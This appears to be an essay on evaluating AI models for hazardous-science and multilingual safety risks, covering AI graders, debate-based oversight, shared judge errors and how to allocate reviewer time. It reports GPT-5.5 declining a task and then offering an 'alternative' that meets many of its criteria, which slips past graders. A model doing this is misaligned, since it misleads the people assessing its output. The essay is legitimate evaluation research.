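Grading a long procedure is harder in one respect than answering a VCT question, because the question tells the test-taker that something went wrong, while a grader has to notice a missing step unprompted. Models often produce answers good enough to hide such a gap. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), OpenAI's test of realistic research tasks, sets a pass mark of 70% of the available points. It reports 109 tasks on which OpenAI's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, earned at least half of the points on average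 but passed less than 20% of the time. The model had found relevant evidence or followed part of the reasoning, then missed a constraint or left a calculation incomplete. A grader with the same weakness could easily accept those answers.

A high score is also weak evidence of real-world danger. SecureBio points out that the VCT doesn't measure hazard, because every technique it covers is standard in beneficial research. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative than older multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, but they argue that scores on such tests give better grounds for reassurance than for alarm. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, whereas one that does well may or may not help an amateur in a real laboratory.

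Ho and Berg name two obstacles that these tests mostly ignore: the physical skill people acquire by doing experiments, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They suspect that sceptics exaggerate the first, and they thought Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter precautions in 2025 because nobody could rule out the risk. But a reviewer judging how dangerous an answer is must weigh both obstacles, and a VCT score is not evidence that a model can do so.

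### AI as the test writer

OpenAI had access to some of the strongest models available when it built *LifeSciBench*, but it still paid people to write the test. The 173 writers all had PhDs and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They wrote 750 tasks and 19,020 grading criteria, about 25 per task. AI seems to have helped mainly with checking. Accepted tasks went through an average of six automated reviews and at least two rounds of expert review, and another 453 experts then assessed the finished tasks. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for using so many scientists on a test of its own models, but the project at least shows that a leading developer still thought their work was worth paying for.

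Some direct evidence from chemistry supports using AI to screen draft questions. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical explanations, GPT-5.2 rated questions on four aspects of quality, and eight chemists rated 600 of the same questions. Agreement, measured by AC₂ (where 1 is perfect), averaged 0.919 between GPT-5.2 and the chemists and 0.913 among the chemists. However, the project had already accepted all 600 questions, so the figures provide little evidence about whether GPT-5.2 would catch a very bad one. AC₂ can also be high when nearly every question gets a similar rating.

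AI can write grading criteria too, if it has something reliable to work from. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a Brazilian model called Sabiá-4 turned the official answers to university entrance exams into criteria, so the examiners had already done the difficult part. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) was more ambitious and used biomedical questions that nobody has answered yet. Each question has a fixed checklist of points that a good answer must mention, admit or avoid. When AI judges used the checklists instead of general scales, the correlation between their scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82, but *OpenBioRQ* put off the comparison with human experts. If a checklist contains a mistake, every judge that follows it will make the same mistake, so agreement between judges doesn't show that their scores are correct.

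### When experts can't supply the correct answers

Expert-written answer keys may not remain reliable either. Seth Donoughe made this argument in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* in 2026, as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI team. He writes that testers have so far built tests by turning expert knowledge into questions and asking other scientists to check them. He argues that once models outperform the best scientists, nobody can write the correct answers, and these tests can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one. He adds that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it would be to put their knowledge into writing.

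The VCT already shows signs of the problem. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. If the models were right, they lost marks for it, so a test with an expert key can never show that a model is better than the experts who wrote the key. Still, GPT-5.5's answers did not match the key on 48% of the questions, and the virologists are unlikely to have been wrong about most of those. The models now outperform individual virologists, but there is no good evidence that they outperform a group with time to review one another's work.

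The argument is stronger against a lone reviewer. Suppose an expert would answer 22% of questions correctly and the model 52%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the expert would be right on about 11% of questions (0.22 × 0.48), and only the model on about 41% (0.52 × 0.78). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the model about four times out of five. This probably exaggerates the problem, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one and some questions are harder for everyone. But it suggests that one virologist shouldn't overrule a strong model without giving reasons that another virologist can check.

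Donoughe proposes tasks that are too hard for experts but have results people can check. For example, a model could predict the outcome of an original experiment, and scientists could then run it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a 2025 study, had already suggested testing whether models can predict unpublished results, and its author thought that tests were already using up the "last drops" of expert consensus. In a related approach, ABC-Bench's makers ran an AI-written robot protocol in a laboratory and confirmed by sequencing that it had assembled the intended DNA.

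*SciPredict* applies the idea to physics, biology and chemistry, using experiments published after March 2025. Specialists describe each experiment's set-up without the result, which the model has to predict. According to Scale AI's *SciPredict* page, models often struggle, so such tests can still distinguish between strong models. However, the tests become outdated quickly, because later models' training data may include the published results.

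Donoughe concedes that experiments can't settle the value of a new idea, a theory or a judgement about what to study next, at least not soon. Hazardous science poses a more basic problem, because testers can't carry out a procedure to find out whether it would produce a dangerous pathogen. Donoughe warns against learning about such things by trial and error. Testers can use a harmless organism instead, but someone then has to judge whether success with it would carry over to the dangerous one.

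If Donoughe is right, a single expert's answer to a test question will lose much of its value. Testers will have a greater need for people who can choose experiments relevant to a real threat, run them safely and interpret the results. SecureBio's plans only partly fit this prediction. It is investing in tests that experiments can check, but it has also built a large network of experts to contribute to its tests and is about to release a second version of the VCT.

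### AI as the grader

*LifeSciBench*'s automated grader checks each criterion separately, much as HealthBench's does. Some criteria, such as whether an answer gives a figure within a certain range, can be checked with little understanding of the science because an expert has already decided what to look for. Even so, the first version of a set of criteria is rarely good enough. In one of the invented examples that McCaslin and colleagues offer as a model for developers' reports, two microbiologists write the criteria, and the team refines them after reading how the automated grader handled test answers.

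Judging scientific reasoning is a harder test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined how AI agents plan experiments, and two researchers with chemistry expertise graded 60 records of the agents' reasoning. On how well the agents reasoned about what an experiment would show, the AI graders' scores correlated at 0.59 with one chemist's and 0.72 with the other's, while the two chemists' scores correlated at 0.65. On this evidence, replacing one of the chemists with the AI graders would have made little difference to the agreement between graders.

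AI graders were even better at comparing the models behind the agents. With scores averaged for each model, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the chemists. This is reassuring for finding out which model reasons best, because averaging partly cancels out errors on individual answers, but less so for a weapons test, where one dangerous answer may matter more than the average.

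Correlation can also hide leniency. If an AI grader gave every answer two points more than a chemist would, their scores would correlate perfectly, but more answers would pass. The safety judges in the government institutes' multilingual tests were too lenient in this way, so testers should compare the level of the scores as well as their order. The chemistry study also measured the quality of ordinary research plans, not how much a plan would help an attacker. No public comparison of AI and expert graders on hazardous biology or chemistry seems to have appeared since RAND's early study of automated grading.

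SecureBio uses an AI grader sparingly in ABLE, its test of whether agents can use specialised biology software. The AI grader scores the planning task against fixed criteria. The eight other tasks rely wherever possible on reference answers, lists of acceptable tools or software measurements. This division seems sensible, because persuasive wording can't raise a score that depends on matching a reference answer.

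### Shared errors and refusals

A second scientist is useful partly because she may have trained in another laboratory and made different mistakes. An AI grader may lack this independence, particularly if it is the tested model or a close relative. In *BLUEX v2*, Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria, graded the answers and was one of the 21 models tested. The team acknowledged this circularity. A human check of the grades produced a kappa of about 0.69 and found no sign that Sabiá-4 favoured any family of models. But the official exam answers limited how far Sabiá-4's errors could spread, and a test of hazardous science may have no such answers.

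The problem gets worse as models improve. In April 2026, a developer that wanted a grader better than every virologist SecureBio had tested could choose between only two models. If it was testing one of them, only the other could be an independent grader, and the two might still share some errors.

Some capable models also refuse to handle hazardous material. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. These models might be more willing to grade answers than to answer questions. But if a grader does refuse, it will probably refuse the most dangerous answers most often. If 100 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader refuses 60 of those and 20 of the others, only 40 of the remaining 920 are dangerous, and the apparent rate of dangerous answers falls from 10% to about 4%.

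A developer can avoid this by grading with a version of its own model that doesn't refuse, though this makes the grading less independent. Using a competitor's model would require the competitor to provide a similar version, and the developer would have to send it the hazardous answers.

The tested model's refusals also complicate grading. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined one of SecureBio's tasks and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the task's criteria. A biologist would see that the alternative contained much of what the user wanted, but an AI grader that stops at the refusal would record the answer as safe.

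### Can AI help a non-specialist to grade?

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a person, or a weaker model, can check the work of a system that knows more. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues gave researchers a way to measure it by publishing GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. An effective assistance method would close that gap. Models have since closed it without human help, and *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that several had matched or passed experts on GPQA's biology questions by April 2025.

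Debate is the best-studied form of assistance. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks a winner, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. A non-specialist grading a laboratory procedure is closer to the judge who sees everything, since she can read every word and still not know whether the procedure would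 work.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simpler kinds of help. In their first study, they recruited 192 people to answer hard two-choice questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people checked the model's long answers by searching online, and some also got research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

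Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either unaided people or the model alone. Much of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy would help less as models become able to answer more of the questions people can, and it doesn't help a grader who knows no virology.

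Carro and colleagues got a better result with stronger AI. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with consultancy it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study collected 507 human judgements across all its experiments.

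The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% is low, since guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply only about 92 participants in that condition, so the margin of error is about 10 points. The researchers also made sure that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, which lowered the scores. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the participants did not improve accuracy.

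Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in this study, unlike in Recchia and colleagues' second study. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% when the researchers kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. That meant discarding 72% of the judgements, and 75% accuracy would still be poor for someone deciding whether an answer is dangerous.

Even without help, the AI judges did much better than the amateurs. Before any debate, and when the researchers had not given them a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each picked the right statement about 85% of the time. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. On these questions, a developer would have got more accurate grades by trusting a fairly ordinary model than by giving amateurs a debate to read. Assisted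 amateurs would need some other advantage to be worth using, such as catching errors that models share.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, the judge's combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions was 14 to 16 points higher with the critic than under consultancy. Most of the gain came from a single independent critique, and further argument added almost nothing.

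The other two combinations showed no benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work less often once it had a critic's assessment to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is plausible and discouraging for hazardous science. A judge can test a critic's claim about a program by working through an example, but someone with no laboratory experience can't test a claim that cells would die at a certain step, so she has to trust the critic.

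Weak judges may do better with formats less combative than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The weakest judges most resemble an untrained grader. But consensus between advisers is dangerous if both have the same misconception, because the grader then sees no disagreement.

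None of these studies seems to have compared how AI-assisted amateurs and specialists grade the same laboratory procedures. That experiment would be fairly easy to run on harmless procedures. Until someone runs it, the evidence better supports using AI to help graders with some scientific training, who can check at least part of what it tells them, than using it to replace that training.

### Looking inside the model

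Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, but this still requires a competent reader. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke down the activity of a very small language model into thousands of features, each of which responds to something particular in the text. To work out what that is, a person reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and looks for what they have in common.

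Three of the features responded to Base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third was puzzling until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded more strongly to those that encoded ordinary text. Anyone who didn't recognise Base64 would have seen three features for gibberish. Features that respond to Hausa insults or to a technique in virology would present a similar problem to someone who doesn't know the language or the field.

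Language models can write the labels instead, as Claude did for many of Bricken and colleagues' features. Researchers can check a label by testing whether it predicts which new passages will activate the feature. But a label such as "technical writing about viruses" might pass this test without showing whether the feature distinguishes vaccine research from something dangerous. No published study seems to have compared automatic labels with experts' labels for hazardous science or low-resource languages, so it is unknown how often automatic labels miss such distinctions.

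A researcher can train a detector on examples of harmful and harmless requests without using the labels. Aziz and colleagues learned a signal from high-resource languages that also worked to some extent in low-resource ones. People or models still have to sort the examples correctly first. A detector of harmful requests also can't show whether the model's answer would work, and judging that requires a scientist.

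## How should scarce reviewers' time be spent?

A test team that can't hire enough reviewers has to decide what its reviewers should read. It can divide review time equally among languages, give more to the languages with the most speakers or the greatest risks, or have AI judges grade every answer and send people only those on which the judges disagree or seem unsure. The team can't move hours freely between languages, because a Yoruba reviewer's spare hours don't help with Khmer. It mostly divides its hiring budget, or the time of a scientist who works with translators in several languages.

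### Equal shares or tiers?

Suppose a team has 80 hours of reviewer time for twelve languages, enough to read 2,400 answers at two minutes each. Equal shares would give each language 200 answers. A tiered plan might give 500 to each of the top three languages, 150 to each of the next four and 60 to each of the last five.

Even if reviewers find no failures, the team can work out how high the failure rate might be. If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of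 investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, so a tester can apply it to each language separately.

The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing no failures in a language whose true failure rate is 2%.

| Plan | Languages | Answers each | Upper limit if none fail | Chance of missing a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 12 | 200 | 1.5% | 2% |
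| Tiered: top | 3 | 500 | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| Tiered: middle | 4 | 150 | 2% | 5% |
| Tiered: bottom | 5 | 60 | 5% | 30% |

Equal shares are better if the team cares most about its least certain language, while tiers are better if the top languages matter much more than the others, for example because they have far more users. One way to choose is to multiply each language's upper limit by its number of users and minimize the total. The best number of reviews is then proportional to the square root of the number of users, so a language with 100 times as many users should get ten times as many reviews. By this measure, the tiered plan is ideal if a top language has about 69 times as many users as a bottom one, and a middle language about six times as many. Gaps that large are plausible, but a team that chose its tiers by instinct may have given the bottom tier too few reviews.

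A single figure for all twelve languages would be misleading, because more than 60% of the answers in the tiered plan come from three of them. If all 2,400 answers are clean, the upper limit on the combined failure rate is about 0.1%. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to report results separately by language, type of harm and method of testing, along with how much the graders disagreed.

Both plans assume one reader per answer. If two people grade every answer, the same 2,400 readings cover only 1,200 answers and all the limits double, reaching 10% in the bottom tier. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people read each of 20 model responses per language. That is 200 readings, the same number a language gets under equal shares, but 20 clean answers would leave a limit of about 14%. The extra readers were useful there because the purpose was to check the benchmark's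 labels rather than estimate a failure rate, and individual readers agreed with the labels on only 72.6% of responses.

### The Forum's tiers and the determined adversary

No programme can test all of the world's 7,000-plus languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers for tests of CBRN and cyber risks. High-priority languages would get full testing, and developers would choose them by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse a model, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families. A second tier would get basic testing. The third, for low-resource languages, would consist of a minimum safety standard and funding for research. The Forum doesn't specify how many languages or answers each tier needs, so a developer could claim to follow the scheme while doing very little for low-resource languages.

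A determined adversary can choose the least-tested language. Translation software lets people use languages they don't speak, so a weakness in a third-tier language is a risk to everyone, not just to its speakers. The Forum accepts this objection and calls for adversarial testing to cover more languages, including those that few people ordinarily use with the model.

Dividing reviewers' time equally doesn't solve the problem either. It reduces the worst limit among the twelve languages from 5% to 1.5%, but provides no information about any other language.

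The objection is weaker where the model barely understands the language, because the adversary also needs a useful answer. In the Yoruba study, four of the six models showed understanding in fewer than a third of their answers. A developer could test comprehension in many languages with harmless questions that software can mark, then assign reviewers to the languages that the model understands well but that have had little safety testing. It would have to repeat the test for each new model, since a model that understands a language better could become worth attacking in that language.

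### What a clean result can't show

The 3/*n* limit assumes that the answers are independent and representative of the use the team cares about. If 200 answers come from 20 prompts, each reworded ten times, they may contain little more information than 20 answers. The limit also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they miss one in four, the limit rises by a third.

Attackers don't send a model a representative sample of prompts. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on how testers question the model and score its answers, as well as on the model itself. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If the true failure rate is 0.6%, the limit for a top-tier language, someone who sends 500 similar prompts has a 95% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker also learns from each refusal and may do much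 better.

Native speakers may therefore provide better evidence by attacking the model themselves than by grading its answers to fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Suppose instead that fixed prompts draw harmful answers 0.1% of the time from an unsafe model and 0.05% from a safe one. Testers would then need about 4,400 answers, all of them harmless, to get equally strong evidence. Kaur works for a security company, APIsec, but the arithmetic is sound. The real success rates matter because a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models can't distinguish them. These rates are hard to find out, though testers could perhaps estimate them by trying the same red-teamers on models whose weaknesses are already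 known.

A reasonable compromise would be to review 150 random answers in each of the twelve languages, for a limit of 2%, and reserve the 20 hours that the other 600 answers would have taken for live probing and suspicious answers. Split evenly, that would be less than two hours per language, so the team should concentrate it on the few languages where early results look worst.

### Sending people only the difficult answers

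In the third approach, several AI judges first label every answer. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree or report low confidence, a person reads the answer.

Disagreement between AI judges is a useful warning, but it misses some errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of English sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and split on 681. If people had reviewed only the split pairs, they could have corrected 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have missed the 29 on which the models were unanimous.

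Reviewing 68% of the items would also save little time. But Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so judges might split less often on a typical safety test.

Unanimous errors are common because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the judges provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

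*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The correlation *φ* among Kohli's nine judges was 0.39, making them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them worth about 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different companies, so paying for better judges may not make their agreement more reliable.

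Automated graders can share errors even when one of them is highly confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that another automated grader had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. The doctors who labelled the 12 items from HealthBench were unanimous, so those items weren't borderline cases.

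An LLM judge's stated confidence can be misleading. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 15 when the description contained nearly everything it needed and its predictions were almost perfect.

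Lail, who works for the AI-evaluation company Composo AI, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises when speakers really disagree about an answer, such as a joke that some find insulting, and more labels won't settle it. The second arises when the judge has too little data to predict what speakers think, and more labels will help. Lail estimated the second kind separately and sent people the 10% of items where it was highest. On sentence pairs like Kohli's, this removed 83% more error than choosing items by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest human labels worked about as well. A safety team could adapt this rule by giving its next free hour of reviewing to the language or type of harm with the fewest human labels. Lail didn't test the rule on safety answers, but it is easy to follow and doesn't rely on the judge's stated confidence.

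*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much damage an error would do, what the review costs and whether it would change anything. For example, reviewing an ambiguous Hausa answer about pathogens is a poor use of a Hausa speaker's time if no biologist is available to work with her. On the paper's own benchmark, a ranking that used all these factors nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another, but that result depended on assumptions about which errors a reviewer could fix.

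### Checking the answers that every judge passed

Because judges can be confidently wrong about the same answers, people also need to read a random sample of the answers that every judge passed. Suppose a model gives 5,000 answers in Yoruba, and the judges pass 4,900 unanimously and split on the other 100. The reviewers have time to read 200 answers. They find 30 harmful ones among the 100 split answers, and two harmful ones among 100 passed answers chosen at random.

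Two harmful answers in a sample of 100 suggest that about 98 of the 4,900 passed answers are harmful, more than three times as many as the reviewers found among the split answers. The sample is small, so the real number could be between about 12 and 345. Without the sample, the team would have reported a harm rate of 0.6%, when its best estimate is about 2.6%.

The sample must be random for this calculation to work. A reviewer who picks out passed answers that look odd may find more harm, but the team can't use the result to estimate how much harm there is among all passed answers. Answers that reviewers read because the judges disagreed aren't a random sample either, so the team can't include them in *n* when it calculates the 3/*n* limit.

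Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels are needed when an AI judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the differences between their labels on that sample are used to correct the overall estimate. To match the precision of 200 human labels, a team needs only 65 if it also has 2,000 AI labels that predict 70% of the variation in people's labels. Adding more AI labels can't bring that number below 60. If the judge predicts only 10% of the variation, matching the precision of 100 human labels still takes 92, even with 400 AI labels. The method will therefore probably reduce human labeling least in low-resource languages, where judges are often weakest and reviewers hardest to find.

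A team can also check more answers of the types for which the judge predicts people's judgments badly. In Kim's examples, this reduced human work by up to 12.9% compared with a uniform random sample, but by only about 2% when the judge's performance varied less across types. A team without a statistician may lose little by sampling uniformly.

For *IndicSafe*, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the answers GPT-4o had graded, a 5% sample balanced across languages, models and types of harm. Their average kappa with GPT-4o was 0.64. Their guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's instructions, which makes the comparison fair. But if the instructions contained a bad rule, both GPT-4o and the annotators might follow it, and kappa could be high despite the error.

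### Enlarging the supply

Several developers could share a pool of reviewers and use them at different times. Government institutes already do something similar in their joint tests. In the ten-language exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, each institute had to find annotators for only a few of the languages. But some languages still had only one annotator, so pooling allowed the tests to cover more languages but did not always provide a second opinion.

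Developers can also share the tests themselves. MLCommons, an industry group, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate that covers 12 types of harm in English, French and Chinese. According to the Forum, MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. These are all widely spoken, so the benchmark won't help much with the least-tested languages.

Companies that share a pool of reviewers still need each model graded separately, because 60 clean Hausa answers from one company's model are no evidence about another's. They save effort by recruiting, vetting and training reviewers once, and by sharing prompts and answer keys. The Forum wants shared infrastructure for CBRN and cyber tests, with strict access controls and regular updates, since a leaked question could end up in several companies' training data.

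In *Beyond the Binary*, a report mainly about openly released models, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that scientists should work with safety institutes continuously, not just through one-off consultations. Their example is the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses advances in chemistry. They also suggest that institutes work with national security agencies and turn secret findings into guidance that others can use.

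Standing contracts could keep language reviewers available between model releases. At an assumed $50 an hour, hiring two speakers of each of twelve languages for ten hours a month each would cost $144,000 a year. That buys 2,880 hours, enough for 86,400 readings at two minutes each, which is 36 times as many as in the earlier example. For languages with plenty of speakers, a large developer that reviews only 2,400 answers is probably choosing not to spend more. Vetted scientists would cost more, and money alone won't soon end the shortage of those who also read a low-resource language.

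Training can help quickly where people already know the language. Singapore's testers began finding biased answers after only a short session. Teams should train more people than they need, since many of the people Google's Amplify project trained didn't go on to contribute queries. Pay probably affects who stays. *BabelSafe*'s annotators earned $12 an hour, well below what RTP-LX paid its transcreators, although the jobs were different.

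### Looking after reviewers

Reading threats, abuse and descriptions of violence for weeks can harm people. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health. The Forum mentions annotators' wellbeing and safety but doesn't set out what protection they should have. A developer could limit the hours that anyone spends on the worst material, pay for counselling in reviewers' own languages and let them refuse certain subjects. Reviewers of secret weapons tests would need a counsellor they were allowed to discuss the work with.

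These protections are hard to provide when a language has only one reviewer. If she takes a month off from reading abuse, testing in that language stops, so she may feel unable to ask for the time. A second reviewer would protect her as well as check her labels. Sending reviewers only suspicious answers could also make the job worse, because nearly everything they read would be unpleasant or difficult to judge. Mixing in random answers that the judges passed would give them some ordinary text.

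### The costs of pooling

If every developer uses the same two Yoruba speakers, an insult that both of them miss will go unnoticed in every model. Human reviewers' errors also overlap, though less than AI judges' do. On the same three datasets, Kohli's measure of independence was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the nine AI judges. A pool drawn from one university or one city would probably be less varied than those annotators. Developers could reduce the risk by rotating reviewers and having someone outside the pool grade part of each test.

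Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for developers. A shared reviewer might see unreleased models from two competitors in the same month, and each company would worry about what she told the other. A public institute could hold the contracts and remove company names from the models' answers, though a reviewer might still recognise a model's style. A directory of reviewers also needs protection, particularly for weapons work. In Catalan's proposed recruitment platform, researchers would see only a reviewer's username, languages and general qualifications until both sides agreed to connect. The same approach could help reviewers of hazardous material stay anonymous.

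A reviewer who depends on the pool for her income may hesitate to criticise the companies that fund it. Having an institute pay and assign reviewers would weaken that pressure, but a national institute might choose people who won't label its own government's propaganda as manipulation, or its reviewers might be afraid to. For political topics, a pool should include speakers who live abroad and don't depend on that government for work.
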